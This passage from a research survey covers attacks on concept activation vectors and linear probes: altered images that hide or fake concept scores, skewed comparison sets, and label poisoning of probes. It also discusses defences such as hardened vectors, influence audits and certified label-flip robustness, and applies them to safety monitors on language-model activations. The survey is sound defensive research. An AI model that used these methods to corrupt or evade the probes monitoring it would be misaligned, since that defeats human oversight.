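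One aim was to make an important concept look unimportant. The table gives the score for stripes in zebra pictures at four layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. This version of the score averages the sensitivities instead of counting their signs.

| Layer | Original pictures | Pictures with random noise | Pictures altered to affect that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
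| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The alterations cut the score by 38 to 58%. Random noise lowered it much less in three of the layers, but in mixed3b the drop from noise was more than half as large as the drop from the attack, so the explanation in that layer was fragile even without an attacker.

The attacker doesn't need to know which layer the user will examine. Whichever layer Brown and Kvinge targeted, the scores at these four layers ended up between 0.17 and 0.44. Targeting a layer other than the one examined sometimes lowered the score more. For example, pictures altered for a later layer, mixed4d, lowered the score at mixed4b to 0.18. The same pictures, altered for InceptionV1, also lowered the stripe score in classifiers of other designs. The score fell in MobileNetV2 and in four of the five blocks tested in a Vision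 Transformer.

The other aim was to make an irrelevant concept look important. Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures so that the classifier represented them more like honeycombed textures. For the class "honeycomb", the scores of all three concepts then rose at every layer tested. A user who trusted these scores would conclude that the classifier uses corgi features to identify honeycombs.

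The attack also changed the output of faceted feature visualisation, a method that uses a concept vector to guide the generation of pictures of what a neuron responds to. This evidence is weaker because most of the change could have come from almost any disturbance. In the published version, Brown and Kvinge (2023) measured how much the generated pictures differed between runs. Two clean runs were 0.26 apart. Attacked runs were 1.34 and 1.39 from the clean ones, but runs with random noise were also 1.14 and 1.21 away.

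### Whether a user would notice

Brown and Kvinge limited the size of the changes to keep them inconspicuous. They print examples of striped pictures before and after the changes, but they don't report testing whether people can tell them apart. A user with only the altered pictures would probably struggle to notice the changes. Anyone with the originals could find them at once by comparing the files, and many of the originals came from a public collection of textures.

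Kim and colleagues had suggested checking a vector by generating an image that activates it strongly and seeing whether the image resembles the concept. Brown and Kvinge tried this with vectors from altered sets for "striped", "honeycombed" and "scaly", at layers mixed3b and mixed4b. The images still resembled the concepts, apart from unnatural colours, even though the same kind of alteration had cut the stripe score from 0.90 to 0.30 at mixed3b and from 0.68 to 0.18 at mixed4b. The toy case may explain why. Its score halves, but the turned vector (0.8, 0.6) keeps 80% of its length along the stripe direction, which could be enough to produce stripes in an image. The experiments were small, and the odd colours might alert someone who had clean images for comparison.

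Repeating the calculation with new random pictures doesn't help either, because every run uses the same altered concept pictures and so gives a similar wrong result.

An outlier detector would have the same difficulty as with reworded text, since the attacker changed every concept picture. But the attack pulls the pictures' activations towards a single point, so they might be unusually close together. A test for unusually low variance might therefore detect the attack, though a filter for high variance would miss it. Brown and Kvinge didn't try a low-variance test, and an attacker who knew about it could presumably preserve some of the spread.

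### Comparison pictures as a point of attack

Brown and Kvinge did not alter the random comparison pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Activation Vectors* that these pictures are also a weak point, because the vector can depend strongly on them and the choice of pictures is rather arbitrary.

They first show that several ways of computing the vector are nearly the same. PatternCAV is the difference of means. FastCAV runs from the average of all the pictures to the average of the concept pictures. If c and r are the averages of equally large concept and comparison sets, FastCAV gives

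c − (c + r)/2 = (c − r)/2

which is half the difference of means and has the same direction. Ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, also approaches this direction as the penalty grows. At that point it no longer corrects for the spread of the data. The shift identity therefore applies to all three, though only approximately to ridge regression.

Moving the concept average c by a vector a has exactly the same effect on c − r as moving the comparison average r by −a. An attacker who can turn c − r by corrupting one set of examples could therefore, in principle, turn it the same way by corrupting the other.

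The comparison set may be easier to tamper with than the concept set. Its pictures don't have to show any particular concept, so an attacker can choose which genuine pictures to include. This creates the same fault as a skewed topic in a steering dataset. For example, half of the striped pictures might show outdoor scenes while none of the comparison pictures do. If the outdoor direction is as long as the stripe direction and at right angles to it, this imbalance turns the vector by 27 degrees, although no picture is false or altered. Drawing many random sets does not protect against this if they all come from the same skewed pool.

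Wenkmann and Garreau found that the vector varies with the random draw, which gives an attacker some choice even when the pool hasn't been tampered with. *Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020) used a vector for "tail" to retrieve cat pictures and repeated the test with 50 random draws. In the classifier VGG16, the share of cat pictures retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%. An attacker could publish whichever draw supported their claim that the classifier had or hadn't learned about tails.

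Schnoor and colleagues made a more abstract attack, manipulating the concept vector directly in activation space. They used a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and pushed the sensitivities of three classes towards signs chosen in advance. They tried two combinations of signs and presented the results as histograms, without reporting the number of pictures or the size of the change.

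They describe this as a worst case, and it is very generous to the attacker. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, some vector will give three class averages any chosen combination of signs, as long as the averages are distinct enough. The experiment doesn't show that a plausible set of comparison pictures would produce such a vector. For now, the argument that the comparison set is as vulnerable as the concept set rests on the algebra and on how widely results vary between random draws.

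### Hardened concept vectors

Soni and colleagues try to make the vector depend less on the comparison set. They shift the inputs so that the concept and random examples are further apart, then average the directions from ten linear classifiers. A second version also takes its random activations from directions perpendicular to the concept examples. The table shows the "tail" test on VGG16.

| Method | Average share retrieved | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
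|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 21 points | 18–86% |
| Wider separation | 81% | 6 points | 62–90% |
| Wider separation, perpendicular random activations | 67% | 13 points | 27–88% |

The first version makes it much harder to pick a convenient draw. Soni and colleagues found similar improvements for "fins" and for two other classifiers. However, their results for "fur" are identical to the last digit in VGG16 and AlexNet, which looks like a copying error. They also tested the method against adversarial attacks, but they altered the pictures that the vector was tested on, so it is unknown whether the method withstands altered concept pictures.

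*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on altered concept pictures. The method addresses a known weakness of concept vectors, which is that different layers can disagree. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports a case in which a concept seemed to count in favour of a class by one layer's score and against it by the next layer's. GCAV merges the vectors from all layers into one, then translates the merged vector back into each layer.

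For the test, He and colleagues used Brown and Kvinge's attack to make "dotted" look important for classifying zebras. The attack altered the dotted pictures so that their activations at one layer of GoogleNet (also called InceptionV1) resembled those of striped pictures.

| Method | Attacked layer, before and after | Average over layers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vector for each layer | 0.52 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.75 |
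| Merged vector | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.37 → 0.53 |

Merging cut the rise in score at the attacked layer from 0.44 to 0.11, but cut the average rise across layers only from 0.29 to 0.16. Because the average rise was then larger than the rise at the attacked layer, merging seems to spread part of the damage to other layers. The average score also crossed 0.5 with the merged vector, which could change a user's conclusion about whether dots count for or against a zebra. The test covered only one concept, class and classifier, and the attack targeted one layer. An attacker who knew about the merging could target several.

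A simpler suggestion is to use the difference of means as the concept vector. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, does this and cites earlier evidence that the difference of means withstands perturbations better than the direction of a trained linear classifier. That is plausible when the perturbations are unrelated to each other, but not in attacks like Brown and Kvinge's, where they all push towards the same point.

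*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) and Sridhar's *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) offer defences for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts as an intermediate step. These defences change how the model is trained, and they protect the model's own concept predictions rather than concept vectors.

### From pixels to words

The same geometry applies to language models, and the example sets are also small, which makes it easy to edit every example. Each of Aidakhmetov and colleagues' datasets has 40 texts, the same as the number of concept pictures. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a study of whether language models can detect changes to their own activations, builds some of its concept vectors from 20 positive and 20 negative sentences.

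Some language-model research also relies on an arbitrary comparison set. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) takes the activation for a single word, such as the name of a concept, and subtracts the average activation over 99 baseline words. Because every concept shares this baseline, skewing it would shift all the vectors the same way, much as the shared neutral statements shifted Reblitz-Richardson's probes. Contrastive pairs give an attacker less freedom because the negative text has to match the positive text, but the attacker can still edit the words in either one.

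An attacker can adjust pixels more finely than words. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and an attacker can use the classifier's gradients to choose which way to change each one slightly. Words can't be changed slightly. Replacing one makes the activation jump, and the available replacements may not move it in the direction the attacker wants. Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that, with limited replacements for each token and limited changes to each text, only finitely many altered datasets exist.

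That number is still very large. If an attacker replaces five tokens in a 60-token text and has ten options for each, there are about 550 billion possible versions. The limit therefore makes the attacker's search harder and less precise but doesn't rule it out, as the rise in compliance with harmful requests showed. However, the size of the effect on images doesn't reliably predict the effect that altering the same number of texts could have.

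A reader can also see every changed word, which isn't true of changed pixels, although the language model that audited the altered texts missed nearly all the replacements. This advantage would disappear if someone built a steering vector from pictures for a model that accepts both text and images, because the attacker could then change pixels instead.

A false TCAV score misleads the person who reads it, while a steering vector rotated by corrupted examples changes the model's behaviour. A safety probe is closer to the TCAV case, since it can give a wrong reading of the model's behaviour but doesn't change it.

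## What poisoning of linear classifiers implies for safety probes

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests deliberate poisoning of the training data for a probe that monitors a language model's activations. Arguments for or against such probes therefore rely on inference, mostly from the mathematics of linear classifiers and from experiments on images and spam.

In the closest direct test, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained logistic-regression probes on activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for 113 classification tasks. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and tested the probes on correct labels. Using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations gave no meaningful advantage in resisting the errors at any level of flipping. They also couldn't use their validation data to choose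 between methods, because it contained the same errors, and the builder of a monitor would have the same problem. But the effects of random flips partly cancel out, and an attacker would choose which labels to flip.

### How one example pulls on a logistic-regression probe

Logistic regression gives each text a probability of showing the trait, p = 1/(1 + e^(−β·x)), where x is the activation and β is the list of weights. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write out how much one training example affects such a classifier. Adding an example with activation x and label y (1 for positive, −1 for negative) changes the weights by approximately

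H⁻¹ r y x

Here r is the probability that the existing probe gives to the opposite label, so it is near 0 when the probe confidently predicts the example's label and near 1 when it confidently predicts the opposite one. The Hessian matrix H measures how strongly the other examples constrain the weights. It is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training examples, plus a term for any penalty on large weights.

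By contrast, an example's effect on a difference of means depends only on its activation and the number of examples. A small case with 100 positive and 100 negative examples shows how much this matters. Each activation consists of two numbers, each 1 or −1. The first number matches the label in 90% of examples, and the second is unrelated to it. Logistic regression without an intercept then gives the weights (2.2, 0), and H is 18 times the identity matrix. The table shows the effect of adding one more example to the positive set.

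| Added positive example | r | Turn of the logistic probe | Turn of the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), ordinary and on the right side | 0.10 | 0.14° | 0.35° |
| (−1, 1), ordinary and on the wrong side | 0.90 | 1.3° | 0.36° |
| (3, 3), distant and on the right side | 0.001 | 0.006° | 1.0° |
| (−3, 3), distant and on the wrong side | 0.999 | 4.7° | 1.1° |

The formula is approximate, and refitting the probe gives 4.1 degrees in the last row. The distant example on the correct side barely turns the logistic probe, though it turns the difference of means by a full degree. The two examples on the wrong side turn the logistic probe about four times as much as they turn the difference of means. Mislabelled texts are therefore a bigger problem for a logistic probe than for the difference of means, while unusual but correctly labelled texts are a smaller one.

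If the last example moves further out along the same line, however, the logistic probe turns by about 45 degrees and then stops, because at that angle it no longer misclassifies the example badly. The difference of means keeps turning, towards 135 degrees.

When each activation is a single number, the probe can't rotate, so outliers shrink its weight instead. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) shows this by adding 5, then 10, outliers to a small dataset, and calls the effect implosion. When each activation has many numbers, implosion can also change the probe's direction, because the numbers that carry the trait lose weight relative to the others. A method that sets small weights to exactly zero may drop those numbers.

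Statisticians have proposed versions of logistic regression that limit this damage, for example by giving less weight to distant examples. *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) compares several of them after adding 10 outliers to samples of 100. Its simulations have only five variables, so they are weak evidence about activations with thousands of dimensions.

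### Penalties, separation and small datasets

With fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always improves the fit. Probe builders therefore add a penalty on the weights β, usually (λ/2)|β|². Adding one example x then moves the weights by at most |x|/λ, whatever its label.

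A very strong penalty keeps r close to one half for every example. If the classes are the same size, this brings the direction close to the difference of means, as with ridge regression. The penalty reduces the extra pull of mislabelled examples, but it also restores the pull of distant examples on the correct side of the boundary.

A probe's direction can be easier to turn when the classes are better separated. If the first number in the example above matches the label in 98% of cases instead of 90%, the ordinary example on the wrong side turns the probe by 3.1 degrees instead of 1.3. For each of the other examples, p(1 − p) falls from 0.09 to 0.02, so they resist changes to the weights less. But the turn may cause fewer mistakes, because few texts lie near the boundary when the classes are far apart.

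The influence formula also tends to underestimate the effect of an example in a small dataset. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects this by dividing an example's estimated influence by 1 − h, where h = p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x is the example's leverage. Leverage measures how much the fit depends on that example alone. At a leverage of 0.5, the ordinary formula gives half the corrected effect, and at 0.9 it gives a tenth.

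The leverages can't add up to more than the number of weights. In one of Rubinstein and Hopkins's datasets, with 40,000 film reviews in 512 dimensions, the average leverage is at most 0.013 and the correction hardly matters. In another, with 1,800 pictures in 2,048 dimensions, the average can be large enough for the correction to matter. Most probe datasets resemble the second. Rubinstein and Hopkins planted one mislabelled picture among photographs of trucks and cars, then removed it and retrained. Their corrected estimate was much closer than the ordinary one to the resulting change.

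This gives builders a way to look for harmful examples that takes little compute, because one fitted probe yields a score for every training text. A builder can also add the scores of a group of texts to estimate the effect of removing them. But the proof assumes that different examples pull the probe in nearly perpendicular directions, which a cluster of planted near-duplicates would violate. An attacker may also target the scores, as *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) demonstrates on logistic regression with features from an image network.

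### Probes that correct for the spread of the data

Some probes divide out the spread of the data, as in the correction that Marks and Tegmark recommend for classification. Their direction is

Σ⁻¹ × difference of means

where Σ is the average covariance within the two classes. The correction gives less weight to directions in which the examples vary a lot. Outliers can therefore affect the probe through Σ as well as through the means.

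Suppose the difference of means is (2, 1) and both coordinates have variance 1, so the correction changes nothing. An attacker then replaces 2% of each class with examples that differ from the class mean only in the first coordinate, half of them by 10 and half by −10. The means stay the same, but the variance of the first coordinate rises to about 3, and the probe's direction turns by 30 degrees. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary example lies about 64 from the mean, so a distance of 10 along one direction would not stand out.

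The correction can also protect a probe. The tight cluster of positive examples that earlier turned a difference of means of length 10 by 33 degrees also raises the average variance in its own direction to about 185. Dividing by that variance almost cancels the shift and reduces the turn to 0.2 degrees. This result assumes an accurate estimate of Σ, which 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions can't provide without further assumptions.

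### When linear classifiers resist planted examples

A rotated probe direction matters for a monitor only if it causes errors. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who want to raise a classifier's overall error rate. The attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and can add poisoned examples numbering up to a fraction ε of the clean dataset's size. Each added example must lie in a permitted region, such as the set of images with valid pixel values.

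Their theorem covers classifiers that minimise a loss, a score for how badly each example fits. Even the best attack can't push the error rate above

L + ε × ℓ(S)

L is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data. S is the width of the permitted region along the weight vector, multiplied by the vector's length, and ℓ(S) is the loss on an example misclassified by that margin. For hinge loss, a common choice, ℓ(S) = 1 + S. With L = 0.05 and 3% poison, the error rate is then at most 14% if S is 2. If S is 20, the limit is 68%, which guarantees almost nothing.

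L is small when the classes are far apart relative to their spread. Linear classifiers should therefore withstand this kind of attack when the classes are well separated, their variance is low and the permitted region is narrow.

Suya and colleagues also solve a one-dimensional case exactly. Each class follows a bell curve, and the classifier consists of a threshold and a rule for which side counts as positive. A weak attack shifts the threshold. If the class means are 4 standard deviations apart, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the error from 2.3% to 3.7%. If they are 2 apart, the same shift raises it from 15.9% to 18.8%. A strong enough attack swaps the two sides, which raises the error in the well-separated case to 97.7%. The swap happens when it reduces the loss on the planted points by more than it increases the loss on the clean data, and it becomes easier as the region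 where points can be planted widens.

The benchmark results for logistic regression with 3% poison broadly fit the theory. Separation here is the distance between the classes' average scores. The table divides it by the standard deviation of the scores, then by the width of the permitted region.

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error, points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
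| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 2.2% | 1.8 | 6.13 | 0.27 |
| Handwritten 6 or 9 | 0.6% | 2.3 | 6.28 | 0.27 |
| Adult (income records) | 20.1% | 2.5 | 4.62 | 0.27 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 5.1% | 5.8 | 4.31 | 0.16 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1.7% | 6.8 | 5.03 | 0.09 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.5% | 33.1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.3% | 33.0 | 1.11 | 0.01 |

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of resistance to poisoning. The most accurate classifier in the table is one of the two easiest to poison, while the least accurate one hardly changes. Dogfish has well-separated classes but a wide region where poisoned points are permitted, and it loses more accuracy than the digits do.

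Builders can estimate both ratios for a probe. The eight toy scores from the introduction average 22 for positives and 6 for negatives, and dividing that gap of 16 by their standard deviation of about 3.5 gives a first ratio of 4.6. The first ratio may be lower for a real monitor. If the scores of McKenzie and colleagues' best probe follow two equally wide bell curves, its detection rate of 43% at 1% false alarms implies a ratio of about 2.2, which is between the ratios for the spam and handwritten-digit datasets. For the second ratio, a builder needs the range of scores that texts can produce, which can only be estimated from a large and varied sample.

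Some evidence from language models also links separation to robustness. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) added noise to activations and found that probes kept an AUROC above 0.96 in layers where the separation was more than about 16 times the noise. However, it did not change the training labels.

Suya and colleagues tested two ways to improve the ratios. Filtering out distant examples narrowed the permitted region for the spam data, but poisoning still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filter. Better features helped more consistently. When linear classifiers were trained to tell trucks from ships using features from several image networks, poisoning tended to raise the error less where the ratios were higher, with a correlation of −0.98 for each ratio. This is encouraging for probes on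 capable language models, if those models' activations separate the trait more clearly.

The comparison covers only overall error, but someone attacking a safety monitor may care about only one kind of text. If that kind makes up 2% of the test set, the monitor could miss all of it while overall error rises by at most 2 points.

### A linear layer on a trusted feature extractor

The experiment closest in design to poisoning a probe uses images. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) froze image networks that nobody had tampered with and trained only a linear layer on their features to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. In one version, the network had already trained on the same pictures without labels. In the other, it had trained on a different collection. The second version is more like a probe, since a language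 model usually hasn't trained on the probe's dataset.

The attacker knew the network and the training data, and could add 1,500 pictures to the 50,000 in the training set. Clean accuracy was 89.7% with the network trained on the same pictures and 93.0% with the other network.

| What the attacker added or changed | Accuracy lost, same pictures | Accuracy lost, different collection |
|---|---|---|
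| Pictures with no limits | 29.5 points | 39.4 points |
| Pictures limited to normal pixel values and kept similar to real ones | 2.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Pictures designed to produce harmful features | 6.3 points | 21.5 points |
| The same, after removal of abnormal pictures | – | 7.2 points |
| Features inserted directly | 36.6 points | 43.0 points |
| Small changes to all 50,000 pictures | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |

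An attacker who can edit features directly does far more damage than one who has to supply normal-looking pictures. Planted pictures made without limits had values about 100 to 290 times as large as those of real pictures and looked like noise. Even among the pictures designed to produce harmful features, a minority caused most of the damage. Removing the 181 abnormal ones out of 1,500 cut the loss from 21.5 points to 7.2.

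The same gap probably exists for text, which also limits the activations an attacker can produce. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a better search might find ordinary-looking inputs that do more harm. Lu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce their most harmful features with normal-looking pictures, but their method was already more effective than earlier ones.

Freezing the network also helped against small changes to every picture. Accuracy fell by under 8 points, compared with about 75 when the same kind of attack targets a network trained from scratch. Those changes were meant to make the data useless for training in general. The rewording attack on steering datasets had the narrower aim of adding one hidden direction, and using a frozen model did not prevent it. A similar attack on a probe might leave its overall accuracy nearly unchanged.

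### Flipped labels aimed at one prediction

Changing one chosen prediction can take far fewer corrupted training examples than lowering overall accuracy. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, attacked an ordinary classifier trained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. Only its top layer was trainable, so it was equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features. For more than 99% of the test pictures, they could reverse the prediction by flipping at most 23 training labels (1.3%). They chose a separate set of flips for each picture, so this doesn't mean that 23 flips would ruin the classifier as a whole. In Suya and colleagues' test on the Dogfish data, 3% poison raised the overall error by only 6.8 percentage points.

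The attack on single predictions may be more relevant to a monitor, because a person who wants one kind of request to pass has no reason to lower accuracy on everything else. A probe dataset of 800 pairs has 1,600 labels, so 1.3% of them would be about 21.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' defence uses a least-squares classifier, which is equivalent to the covariance-corrected probe above. With labels of 0 and 1, its score for a new text is

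α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

and a score of at least 0.5 counts as positive. Each α depends on the activations but not on the labels, so flipping label i changes the score by exactly αᵢ. If a text scores 0.8 and the most influential positive labels contribute 0.05 each, flipping seven of them brings the score down to 0.45. A builder can sort the contributions to find the smallest number of flips that would change any given prediction.

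To obtain a classifier with a guarantee, they imagine flipping each training label at random with probability q, training a classifier on every possible result and letting them all vote. If the winning side gets a share p of the vote, the prediction is safe from up to

log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

flipped labels, rounded down. A 99% majority guarantees nothing when q is 0.1 but covers 4 flips when q is 0.3. More random flipping usually makes the majority smaller, so the best q depends on the data. The vote takes no actual retraining, because the score's simple form allows a direct bound on p.

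With the same 23 flips on the dog and fish pictures, 81.3% of the defended classifier's predictions were correct and guaranteed not to change. On CIFAR-10, half of the test predictions were correct and guaranteed not to change with up to 175 flips, or 0.35% of the 50,000 labels. The defense lowered accuracy on handwritten 1s and 7s from 99.1% to 94.5%.

The method should transfer easily to probes, which already use fixed features. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that it also covers attacks that alter the images but not the labels, since changing either creates a mismatch between them. But altering the inputs also changes the α values, which the proof treats as fixed, so the guarantee doesn't apply to rewritten texts.

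### Auditing labels with features that never saw them

A builder can try to find and remove wrong labels instead of tolerating them. Many older methods look for suspicious examples in the features of a network trained on those same labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested how much this reliance on suspect labels matters. They used an attack on CIFAR-10 that changes 3% of the labels but none of the pictures. A faint pattern then makes the classifier assign 99.7% of trucks to a wrong class.

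The audit scores each picture by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. When the attack linked dogs to cats, the choice of features largely determined how well the audit separated wrong labels from correct ones.

| Features used by the audit | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Network trained on correct labels (a benchmark) | 0.995 |

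A probe builder starts in the favourable position, because the language model's activations don't depend on the probe's labels. But the two texts of a contrastive pair are almost identical, so a correctly labelled text may have mostly neighbours from the other class. In the toy data from the introduction, two of the three nearest neighbours of the positive example (4, 7) are negative. Comparing its distances to the class averages would classify it correctly, because it is 3.4 from the positive average and 3.9 from the negative one.

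Dey and Islam also tested an audit that compares each picture with class averages. When the attack linked trucks to deer, the audit removed the attack by deleting 6% of the data, while the strongest published defence deleted 20% of every class and gave lower accuracy. For three harder combinations of classes, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained.

Methods with higher detection scores didn't always produce safer classifiers. When the attack linked dogs to cats, one method had a better AUROC than the class-average audit but left the attack 2.6 times as successful as the audit did. Removing more wrong labels also stopped helping beyond a certain point. The class-average audit, which worked best against a fixed attack, was the first to fail when the attacker knew about it. A builder should therefore retrain the probe after an audit and test it again, preferably on the kinds of text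 an attacker would most want it to miss.

### Cleaning from a few verified examples

A builder who can check some examples by hand can use them to judge the rest. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training picture with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. It uses a feature extractor trained on separate data and gives more weight to verified examples that are more similar to the picture. For example, with a scale factor of 10, if a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to a poisoned example and 0.5 to a clean one, the poisoned example gets 98% of the weight.

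The method was tested on attacks that alter pictures slightly and leave their labels correct. When the attack aimed to misclassify one particular picture, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10 and discarded less than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of cases. Having clean examples from every class mattered more than having many clean examples. For a monitor, this suggests verifying texts from every topic and source before adding more of the same kind.

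The method needs some confirmed poisoned examples, which a builder may not have until after an incident. A set that is only presumed clean is a weak substitute. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which five defences failed when less than 1% of their trusted data was poisoned. In that earlier work, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

Checking is especially important for monitors that developers retrain on new data after each incident, since every update gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) corrupted a classifier through its retraining data at a poisoning rate of 1%, though it was a fine-tuned text classifier rather than a probe.

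A direct test on probes would not be hard to run. Researchers could corrupt 1%, 3% and 10% of a public probe dataset, either at random or by targeting a particular kind of harmful text, and fit a difference-of-means probe and a penalised logistic regression to each version. The most useful measurement would be how much of that harmful text each probe misses at a 1% false-alarm rate, with the threshold set once on verified negatives and once on the corrupted data.
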